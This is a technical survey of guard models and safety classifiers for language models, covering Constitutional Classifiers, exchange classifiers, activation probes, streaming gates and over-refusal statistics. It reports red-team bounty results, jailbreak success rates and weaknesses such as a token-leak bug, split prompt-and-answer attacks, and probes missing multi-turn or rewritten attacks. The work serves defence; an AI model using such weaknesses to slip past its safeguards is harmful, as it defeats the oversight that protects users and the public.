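OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier is not given the policy behind its labels. It infers the policy from thousands of examples, so a change of policy means new labels and retraining. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a policy as input at run time, together with the content to be judged, and write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating without labelling any posts first. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

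OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was right on 46.3% of items in an internal test, compared with 32.5% for the general model it came from. The test is demanding because each item comes with several policies and counts as correct only if the model's verdict on every policy is right. A model that was 86% accurate on each of five policies would score 47% if its errors were independent.

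OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than those that reason, and that reasoning takes a lot of compute. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute.

It is unclear whether reasoning is worth the extra compute. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), researchers trained a reasoning guard and a small classifier on the same data, then removed only the reasoning to isolate its effect. Reasoning did not improve accuracy. The small classifier used about a hundredth of the compute and caught far more harm under a strict limit on false positives. The reasoning guard may do worse under that limit because a model that has just written out reasons for a verdict gives it a probability close to 1, which leaves few intermediate scores for a threshold to separate. The researchers caution that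 current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning. Their result also does not rule out OpenAI's claim that reasoning helps a model apply a newly written policy.

*AdaGuard* (2026) presents a compromise in the form of a guard model with 4 billion parameters that selects which policies to reason about. The model reached an F1 of 88.2 on policies supplied at run time, higher than any other dedicated guard model in the comparison. Gemma-4-26B, a much larger general model with no guard training, reached 88.8. For run-time policies, the main benefit of specialised training may therefore be that the classifier needs less compute to run.

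A classifier described as having fixed categories may still accept a different policy at run time. *RePolicy* (2026) groups Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard with the fixed-category models, and DynaGuard and Granite Guardian with those that take a user's rules or criteria. But *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave Llama Guard 4 a policy for the social network Bluesky in place of its own. It also tested Shieldstral, whose developers had trained it to accept changing policies, by running it ten times on each post, once for each type of harm. A post passed if every score was below 0.5. Otherwise, it got the label with the highest score.

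| Guard model | Policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Six categories, replaceable in the input | Safe or unsafe, with categories |
| Qwen3Guard | Nine fixed categories | Safe, controversial or unsafe |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Written by the operator | Label with written reasoning |
| Shieldstral | Written by the operator | One score per type of harm |
| AdaGuard | Written by the operator | Violation or compliance, with optional reasoning |

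### Constitutional Classifiers

Those guard models cover many kinds of harm, most of them mild. Sharma and colleagues built Constitutional Classifiers for a narrower purpose, to block help with weapons of mass destruction. They mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a field, because a non-expert would need many reliable answers to build a weapon.

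The constitution lists forbidden and allowed content in plain language. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and delivering certain restricted chemicals. The allowed list has three groups: ordinary chemistry, such as school experiments and common medicines; harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as forging an ID; and all other harmless subjects. Including the second group teaches the classifier to leave other harms to other safeguards.

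Sharma and colleagues turned the constitution into training data in four steps:

1. A helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse, writes prompts for the categories on both lists and then answers them.
2. Another language model filters out any refusals.
3. Software creates variants of the examples by translating them, rewording them, changing the instructions around them and adding known jailbreak formats. The meaning and the label stay the same.
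4. The researchers add a pool of harmless prompts and answers from contractors.

For an early prototype, the researchers also had a model invent new attacks. They dropped this step from the later chemical-weapons version because it produced supposedly harmless examples that were too close to forbidden content, which made the labels unreliable.

Including examples from the allowed list in the training data improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%, even though the data included the contractors' harmless pool either way. This is because the operator must keep false positives under a limit. If a classifier gives high scores to ordinary chemistry, the operator must set the threshold above those scores, which lets some harmful text through. Training on harmless chemistry lowers those scores, so the operator can lower the threshold.

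Classifiers fine-tuned from a base model did better than those fine-tuned from a model with safety training. Sharma and colleagues suspect this is because safety training instils a definition of harm that conflicts with the constitution, for example that all talk of explosives is harmful.

The system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt inside a template that asks whether it is harmful, and its score comes from the next token, much as in Llama Guard. The output classifier reads only the answer and gives a new score after every token, using a small added layer called a value head. Its training minimises

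L = λ · L_next + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not, and pₜ is the score after token t. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is −ln pₜ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. For a harmful answer, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ is its weight. Summing BCE over the tokens trains the classifier to recognise a harmful answer from its first few words.

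Predicting a verdict token was more accurate than using a value head for both classifiers. The researchers still chose the value head for answers because it made it simpler to check text during generation. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of variation generally raised the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

### Setting two thresholds together

Sharma and colleagues maximised the detection of jailbreaks within three limits, which applied to the whole system:

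- at most 0.5 percentage points of added false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs
- at most 5% false positives on single-turn WildChat prompts
- at most 5 percentage points of added false positives on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal

The two classifiers share each allowance, so the best threshold for one depends on the other's mistakes. The researchers therefore had to search over pairs of thresholds. Suppose the input classifier wrongly flags 0.3% of multi-turn conversations and the output classifier wrongly flags 0.4%. If they flag different conversations, the total is 0.7%, which exceeds the allowance. If the output classifier also flags every conversation that the input classifier flags, the total is 0.4%, which is within the allowance.

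The limits differ in strictness because they apply to different kinds of data. OR-Bench focuses on prompts likely to trigger over-refusal, so 5 points on it can correspond to a much lower rate in ordinary use. The rate can also be low across general conversations but high among chemists.

### Tests with human attackers

Sharma and colleagues tested the prototype through a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. The attackers tried to get the system to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. They knew how the system was built and could usually resubmit once after feedback. Judging by usage logs, they spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

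A language model graded each answer against a list of key points drawn from a helpful-only model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an average helpful-only answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When success required the full detail of a helpful-only answer, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no attacker succeeded on more than six across all their reports.

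A software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which led to a report of what at first seemed to be a universal jailbreak. The whole system needs testing, because a classifier protects users only if the software around it works.

The researchers then replayed a random 10% of the attackers' prompts against different versions of the system.

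| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| With refusal training | about 14% |
| With refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| With refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Most of these prompts failed even on the helpful-only model, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute rates. The two classifiers together removed about 96% of the successes that remained after refusal training. However, these results come from the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so they do not show how a usable system would perform.

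Leaks of partial information may matter less for long tasks. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which every step must succeed. They assume that an attacker using a helpful-only model has a 95% chance of success at each step. With the classifiers, they assume that the attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail 40% of the time, and that half the detail gives a 50% chance of success. The chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing is lower by a factor of (0.95 / 0.77)⁵⁰, or about 36,000. They acknowledge that this is only an illustration, because a real attacker who failed at one step could ask again.

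### The automated test and the cost

The later system used smaller classifiers, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its automated test used ten questions about chemical weapons in many jailbreak formats. The researchers kept only prompts that obtained harmful answers from a helpful-only model. They also set aside 5,681 prompts in formats not used to train the classifiers. A jailbreak counted as successful only if the answer was not a refusal, addressed the original question and covered at least a quarter of the topics in helpful-only answers, including at least two harmful ones.

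In this test, mentioned in the first section, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%. No single format worked on all ten questions. If the attacks used to tune the thresholds included these prompts, the result overstates how well the classifiers work, but the effect should be small because there were only two thresholds to tune.

Sharma and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself as the classifier, without fine-tuning it. They gave it instructions alone, instructions to reason first, or 32 examples. Compared with the fine-tuned Haiku classifiers, all three versions let more attacks through, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more to run.

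The fine-tuned classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers estimated this from Anthropic's prices per token and 1,000 real conversations, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. Input made up about 97% of the text the classifiers read, so most of the added cost came from reading prompts. The percentage increase in cost would be lower for a service with short prompts and long answers, because writing a token costs much more than having a small classifier read it. The estimate assumes that the output classifier reads each answer once, after it is complete.

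### Judging an answer together with its prompt

The output classifier in this system checks the answer without the prompt. An answer such as "Yes, but use twice as much of the second one" could be about cake or a weapon, depending on the question. The input classifier checks the question, but it runs before there is an answer. A prompt and an answer can each look harmless even when the exchange as a whole is harmful, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this.

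Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the prompt that produced it. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the prompt and the answer so far after each batch of tokens. The researchers' existing input classifier worked well on whole exchanges, so they used it unchanged instead of training a new model, and dropped the output classifier. This took about 50% more compute than the old pair, because a Haiku-sized model now checked the answers in place of a smaller one.

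Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs by having human attackers try to get answers to eight target questions. They set both systems' thresholds to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions and each of those answers scored at least half as much as one from a model without safeguards.

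| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0088 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find those attacks | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |

The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. If every query had the same chance of success against either system, two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would still be found in the exchange classifier system about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 with separate classifiers and Claude Opus 4 with the exchange classifier. The researchers doubt that this made much difference because they think robustness depends mainly on the classifier. Two later systems in the same paper are better evidence for the improvement. Both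 use exchange classifiers within a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute is followed by one that uses more. Attackers found vulnerabilities in these systems at the same or a lower rate.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are language models that no efficient external filter on prompts or answers can make safe. They accept that the models in their main proof behave in contrived ways. The result therefore rules out an efficient filter that is guaranteed to make every model safe, but an operator cannot use it to predict how well a filter will work on a particular model.

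## Checking text while it is being written

A classifier that judges only finished answers makes the user wait for the whole text. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, the wait for a 300-token answer is at least six seconds. Chat products normally avoid this wait by streaming, which means showing each token as soon as the model produces it. As Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predict, Don't React*, an operator with a whole-answer classifier must either hold the text back, which slows the product down, or show it before the classifier has judged it, which lets users read harmful text.

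A gate that checks an answer during streaming has to judge a prefix, the part written so far, and prefixes are often ambiguous. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) gives the example of an answer that starts "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". It could turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. A streaming gate can therefore cut off an answer that would have stayed harmless, or recognise a harmful one only after the user has read the important part.

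Streaming also makes redrawing harder, because the system cannot take back text that the user has read. One compromise is to delay the output slightly with a buffer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a test of CARE, a framework that uses a 40-token buffer. When the guard model flags something, the system goes back, steers the model towards a safer continuation and generates again, up to five times. The share of safe answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model. The retries made users wait for about 70 extra tokens on average.

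### How small error rates add up

A streaming gate normally treats an answer as harmful if any token triggers a flag, and the tests in *NExT-Guard* (2026) count verdicts in the same way. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags each token of a harmless answer with probability ε, independently of the others. The chance of cutting off an answer of N tokens is then

P(cut off) = 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

If the classifier's false-flag rate per token, ε, is 0.1%, the gate cuts off 26% of harmless 300-token answers and 63% of harmless 1,000-token answers. To cut off only one in 1,000 harmless 300-token answers, the gate would need a classifier that makes at most about one false flag per 300,000 tokens.

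Real scores are not independent, because the classifier reads almost the same text at one token as at the next, so false flags tend to come in runs. If each run lasts 20 tokens and the overall false-flag rate is still 0.1% per token, the gate cuts off about 1.5% of 300-token answers. That is far lower than the 26% for independent scores, but it is 15 times the per-token rate and grows with the length of the answer.

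The simplest remedy is to require two flagged tokens in a row, as the streaming version of Qwen3Guard does. If errors were independent, this would reduce the 26% to about 0.03%. It helps much less when false flags come in runs, since a run of 20 would still trigger the rule.

### Averaging scores and weighting the loss

Cunningham and colleagues, whose exchange classifier judges an answer together with its prompt, also built a streaming classifier that adds almost no computation. It is a linear probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the model it protects, and a linear one multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Write ψₜ for the activations at token t, w for the weights and b for a learned constant. The probe's raw score, or logit, is

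zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it into a number between 0 and 1.

To reduce false alarms, Cunningham and colleagues average the logits of the last 16 tokens during training:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token has a logit of 20 and the 15 before it have −5 each. On its own, that token would score almost 1. The average over all 16 is −3.4, which gives a score of 0.03 and no flag. A harmful passage still raises the average because it raises the logits of many consecutive tokens. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens let more attacks through. Once the probe is in use, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens replaces the window, because the software needs to store only one number for it.

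The other change concerns training. The labels cover whole exchanges, so nothing in the data marks where an answer turns harmful. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built had the whole answer's label as its target at every token, even in a harmless opening. Consider two exchanges that begin with the same harmless words, one of which later turns harmful. A plain loss pulls the score for those shared words towards 0.5, because half of the labels are "harmful". The probe's loss instead gives each position its own weight:

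L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ)

Here y is the label of the whole exchange (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and BCE is the binary cross-entropy from the previous section. The sums start at the sixteenth token, where the first full window ends. The general formula also divides the logits in the weights by a temperature, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1.

The weights grow exponentially with the logit, so the loss depends mostly on the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. In a harmful exchange, for example, the probe might correctly give 100 harmless positions an averaged logit of −5 each, and the 50 harmful positions that follow +5 each. A plain average of the losses would still be 3.3, nearly all from the harmless opening. Under the weighted loss, the opening gets less than 0.01% of the weight and the total is 0.007. The probe can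 therefore give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty.

The classifier cannot avoid the loss by scoring a whole harmful exchange low, because the weights always add up to 1. If all 150 positions were at −5, the loss would be 5. The formula also penalises false alarms heavily. In a harmless exchange with one position at +5 and 149 at −5, the loss is about 5, compared with 0.04 for a plain average. This matches actual use, where a single flag stops the answer. In the researchers' tests, averaging and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best.

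### What a probe costs and what it catches

A separate classifier has to process the text from the beginning, whereas a probe uses activations that the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which they take to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B needs about two operations for each of its 4 billion parameters, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many. However, a probe works only with the model it was trained on and needs access to that model's activations.

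The researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, none of whom had contributed training data. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe when it read all layers, and more succeeded when it read fewer. The probe did better than a text classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost as well as one fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Because the attacks were recordings, the test did not measure how well the probe works when people try to fool it.

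Combining the probe with the text classifiers helps because they make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's ranking of the recorded attacks agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller text classifier's ranking did, even though all three had learned from similar data. One plausible reason is that the protected model must decode a disguised request before it can answer, and the probe reads the activations from that process, whereas a text classifier has to decode the request itself.

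The final system adds the two logits with fixed weights:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 4 and the classifier −2, the combined result is 1.3, or a score of 0.79. Separately, they would score 0.98 and 0.12, so a strong signal from one can outweigh mild doubt from the other. On the recorded attacks, a combination of this kind beat either classifier alone, as well as a pair of text classifiers that needs more compute. The researchers chose the best weights for these comparisons using the test attacks themselves, which inflates the result a little, but equal weights did almost as well.

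### A cascade that refuses only at the second stage

The final system of Cunningham and colleagues is a cascade that works as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes.
2. If the score stays below a low threshold, the answer continues.
3. If the score exceeds it, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
4. The system combines the two logits and refuses only if the result is above a second threshold.

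The probe can raise many false alarms because they use some computation but do not interrupt the user. In a December 2025 trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and fewer than one in a hundred of those cases would have ended in a refusal. However, an attack that never raises the probe's score above the first threshold never reaches the second classifier. If the probe escalated 99% of harmful exchanges and the second classifier caught 95% of those, the cascade would catch about 94% of harmful exchanges.

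An earlier cascade used a small text classifier as its first stage instead of a probe. Each first-stage check took about a third as much compute as a second-stage check, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If a second-stage check takes 1 unit of compute, the average exchange took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it in the first stage. A probe takes almost no compute, so replacing the classifier with one and escalating 5.5% of traffic lowers the average to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier figure. This agrees with the measured reduction.

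| System | Compute | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The percentages compare the compute used by the safeguards, not the total compute used to run the model. If the oldest system added about 24% to that total, as Sharma and colleagues estimated for a similar pair, the newest would add less than 1%. Part of the saving comes from updating the second-stage classifier and the software around it, rather than from the design. That update alone accounted for a threefold reduction.

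Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. The rate of vulnerabilities found is the lowest in the table, but one success is weak evidence of small differences between systems. If the final system were as vulnerable as the earlier cascade, attackers would have found one vulnerability or none about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, that would happen about 12% of the time. The evidence that the final system saves compute is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust.

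Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade that answered every question in detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The figures for the final system come from the same kind of programme, so they do not show how well it would resist such experts.

### Long prompts and Gemini

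In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes check the prompt rather than the streamed answer, but a long prompt creates the same problem as a long answer. The researchers hid harmful requests in large amounts of code and built harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

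| Classifier | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% |

Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes a short harmful request until it barely affects the average. Taking the highest running average detects the request, but it gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to trigger a flag, and the false-positive rate rises from about 1% to almost 14%. The probe that uses the highest running average resembles Anthropic's, but it was trained without the weighted loss.

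The selected probe first passes the activations through a small neural network. It then computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens, with learned weights that favour the informative tokens, and uses the highest average. The researchers trained it only on shorter prompts. Training a similar probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for all the long prompts did not fit in the processors' fast memory, so the software had to keep swapping them in and out.

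Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model used as a classifier. The selected probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. But the probe did worse than Flash on attacks spread over several turns (26% missed, compared with 14%) and on prompts that another model had rewritten to disguise the request (42%, compared with 21%).

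Their cascade uses a different rule from Anthropic's. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high and defers to the language model only in between. This saves calls on obvious attacks, but it also lets the probe flag a prompt without the language model checking it. With about 8% of prompts deferred to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, but the error bars overlap, so here too the saving is clearer than the gain in accuracy. Google has used the findings in probes now running on its public Gemini services, but the researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

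### Whether a linear probe is enough

The two companies' results do not show how complex a probe needs to be. Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026) argue in *AlignTree* that a purely linear probe can miss harmful prompts. Their gate, which also checks only the prompt, uses two kinds of signal from the protected model's activations. The first measures how far the activations at the last token point along the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The second comes from support vector machines, small classifiers that here can draw curved boundaries between the two groups. A random forest of 50 shallow decision trees combines the signals into one score.

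The researchers tested the gate on nine small open models. The table shows attack success rates for two of them.

| Attack set | Qwen2.5-0.5B alone | With AlignTree | Gemma-3-12B alone | With AlignTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareGen | 91% | 4% | 24% | 10% |
| PromptInject | 50% | 41% | 50% | 40% |
| PAIR | 51% | 6% | 36% | 10% |
| AutoDAN | 48% | 0% | 6% | 1% |

The random forest was trained on other examples of PAIR and AutoDAN attacks, so those rows measure performance on familiar methods. Of the two unfamiliar sets, AlignTree blocked most of MalwareGen but little of PromptInject. It caused no additional refusals on four sets of harmless questions, but these were school science and common-sense questions, which should be easy for a safety classifier.

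The evidence for curved boundaries is mixed. When Goren and colleagues restricted the support vector machines to straight boundaries, the success rate of MalwareGen attacks on the Qwen model rose from 4% to 61%. On Gemma, the straight version did better on both unfamiliar sets. AlignTree took little time to run in either form. Llama-3.1-8B protected by AlignTree took 37 seconds on 100 science questions, compared with 104 seconds when Llama also judged its own answers.

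### Guard models that follow the stream

An operator who cannot read the protected model's activations needs a separate guard model to check the text as it streams. An ordinary guard model can do this by rereading the answer every 32 tokens, but the amount it reads grows faster than the answer does. For a 320-token answer, it would read 1,760 tokens of answer text in ten passes. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard reads each token once and keeps its intermediate results, so its running time grows almost in proportion to the length of the answer. It adds two small classification layers to a Qwen3 model, one that classifies the prompt and another that classifies each token of the answer.

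The Qwen team located the first unsafe token in each training answer, whereas the probe at Anthropic needs only a label for the whole exchange. For each prefix, several models wrote continuations. If at least 85% of these were unsafe or controversial, a large Qwen model judged the prefix by itself, because models may continue even an innocent opening in a harmful way. The team labelled the first token to meet both conditions, and every token after it, as harmful.

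The 4-billion-parameter version has an average F1 of 81.0 on six English benchmarks for answers, compared with 83.6 for the version that reads the complete text (both in strict mode). Human annotators also marked the sentence in which each of 813 answers became unsafe, and the first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. Detection was harder in 569 samples that included the model's reasoning, where the guard found the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

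StreamGuard, a guard built by Kavumba and colleagues, predicts how harmful the answer is likely to become instead of relying on the boundary. To create a training target for a prefix, the researchers had four models write four continuations each and averaged the 16 harm scores. An opening such as "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but it gets a high target if most continuations supply them. The researchers compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard on the same 813 answers, counting a flag as on time if it came before the end of the marked sentence. They also ran both guards on harmless answers to alarming-sounding prompts.

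| Guard (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

Forecasting did not produce more false alarms in this test. However, StreamGuard had an advantage, because Qwen3Guard scored the continuations used in its training, and both Qwen3Guard and the test come from the Qwen team.

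In 91% of the 813 answers, the marked sentence is the first one. A guard could therefore do well on timing by classifying only the prompt. Lenin and colleagues found this shortcut in the first version of their guard, HaloGuard 2.0. They gave it pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and it classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so the prompt was usually enough to predict the label.

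They then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 additional answers. This set paired each safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same prompt, and about half of the unsafe answers began harmlessly. Averaging the weights of the two models raised the F1 on the six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false positives from 1,465 to 912. The gain may be smaller on unfamiliar data because the new examples targeted errors that the guard had made on these same benchmarks, although the researchers excluded the test items themselves. The final guard still missed 30% of the harmful answers in one benchmark, WildGuardTest.

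HaloGuard 2.0 treats isolated high scores differently from Anthropic's probe. It flags an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. Lenin and colleagues avoid averaging scores over many tokens because a harmful answer can be only one to three tokens long. Benchmarks contain too few such answers to reveal this weakness of averaging. Averaging is less risky in a gate against weapons instructions, which are rarely that short. The guard has 0.8 billion parameters and can check 64 answers at once on a single H100 processor, at an average of 0.37 milliseconds per token.

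## How often gates refuse harmless requests

Published refusal rates for gates range from 0.036% to 44%. Better classifiers explain part of that range, but researchers also use "refusal rate" for several different quantities:

- Refusals on production traffic: the share of real requests that the gate refuses, or the rise in refusals when the developer switches the gate on.
- Flags on logged chats: the share of an existing collection, such as WildChat, that the classifier flags. Developers often set the threshold to reach a chosen value here, so the figure is partly a design decision.
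- Refusals on prompts chosen to look harmful: the share of a benchmark of alarming but harmless prompts that get no answer.
- Flagged sessions: the share of sessions with at least one flag. This share grows with the length of the session. If a gate flags 0.05% of exchanges independently, it flags 1% of sessions with 20 exchanges.

### Refusals in ordinary traffic

The table gives refusal rates for Anthropic's gates against weapons instructions. The first rate comes from Sharma and colleagues, and the other four come from Cunningham and colleagues.

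| Gate | What the figure counts | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers, 2025 | Extra refusals | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points |
| Input and output classifiers, later version | All refusals by the gate | Production queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | All refusals by the gate | Production queries | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | All refusals by the gate | Production queries | 0.036% |
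| Cascade with probe | All flags | Production queries | 0.050% |

The last figure comes from a month-long shadow trial, in which the gate scored live traffic without blocking anything. The other three production figures come from the first week after each launch.

All five figures include any flags on harmful requests, so they overstate the rate of false refusals. The first is also imprecise, because an increase of 0.38 points on 5,000 conversations is only 19 conversations. Sampling error alone makes anything from about 0.2 to 0.55 points plausible.

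Cunningham and colleagues describe their final rate of 0.050% as substantially lower than the 0.38% in the earlier paper. Most of this apparent improvement came before they added the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe. The gate in the second row has the same basic design as the one in the first, and its rate was already 0.073%.

The figures of 0.38 and 0.073 are not directly comparable because Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, which can contain several queries, whereas 0.073 is a percentage of queries. If a gate refuses each query independently with a probability of 0.073%, it interrupts 0.36% of five-query conversations, which is almost the same as the older figure. The thresholds also differed, as Cunningham and colleagues aimed to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a stricter limit than Sharma and colleagues had set.

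Two other differences work in the opposite direction. The 0.38 points exclude requests that the model would have refused anyway, while the 0.073% includes them. The older gate covered only chemical weapons, while the newer one also covers biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Sharma and colleagues' method had a false-positive rate of 1.74% for this wider range, as mentioned in the first section. The published data do not show how much each difference contributes.

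The four production figures are easier to compare with each other, although they cover different periods and three different Claude models. The exchange classifier refused about half as often as the pair of classifiers it replaced. The final cascade refused more often than the cascade before it, so its advantage is that it needs less computation. The first two systems refused less in production than the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues had aimed for on WildChat. The logged chats therefore overestimated these two systems' production refusal rates, by a factor of 1.4 for one and 2.6 for the other.

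### Why most flags are false

In the first section's example, where one answer in 100 was harmful, just over half of the flags were false. This share rises as harmful requests become rarer. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 84% of its 595 flags are false.

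In general, if a share π of exchanges is harmful, t is the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are false = (1 − π)f / [πt + (1 − π)f]

The result depends heavily on π, which operators rarely know. The table keeps the same classifier and changes only the share of harmful exchanges.

| Harmful exchanges | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Share of flags that are false |
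|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 34% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 500 | 84% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 500 | 98% |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart by overall flag rate, which is 0.060% in one and 0.051% in the other. An operator who sees a production flag rate like those at Anthropic can conclude that the false-positive rate is at most about that figure, but has to read a sample of the flagged exchanges to learn how many flags are false.

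If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, an operator who suspends accounts after a single flag would suspend about five harmless users for every harmful one, assuming each flag comes from a different user. Waiting for several flags on the same account helps only if false flags are spread randomly across users, but in practice they tend to be concentrated among people in particular fields.

### Chemistry, law and other sensitive subjects

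A gate with a low average false-positive rate can still refuse a small group's harmless requests often. If a group sends 1% of all requests and the overall false-positive rate is 0.05%, the group's own rate could be as high as 5% if nobody else is ever wrongly refused. Biologists and security researchers are likely candidates, because their ordinary questions use the same vocabulary as harmful ones.

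Sharma and colleagues measured this effect for chemistry. They used a language model to find WildChat conversations about chemistry and sampled 1,000 of them, half single-turn and half multi-turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers therefore nearly doubled refusals, and the increase was about nine times the 0.38 points on general traffic. If flags were independent, a chemist who asked 30 such questions a day would meet at least one extra refusal on about 65% of days, compared with about 11% at the general rate. The language model selected conversations by subject without screening for harm, so a few of these blocks may have been correct.

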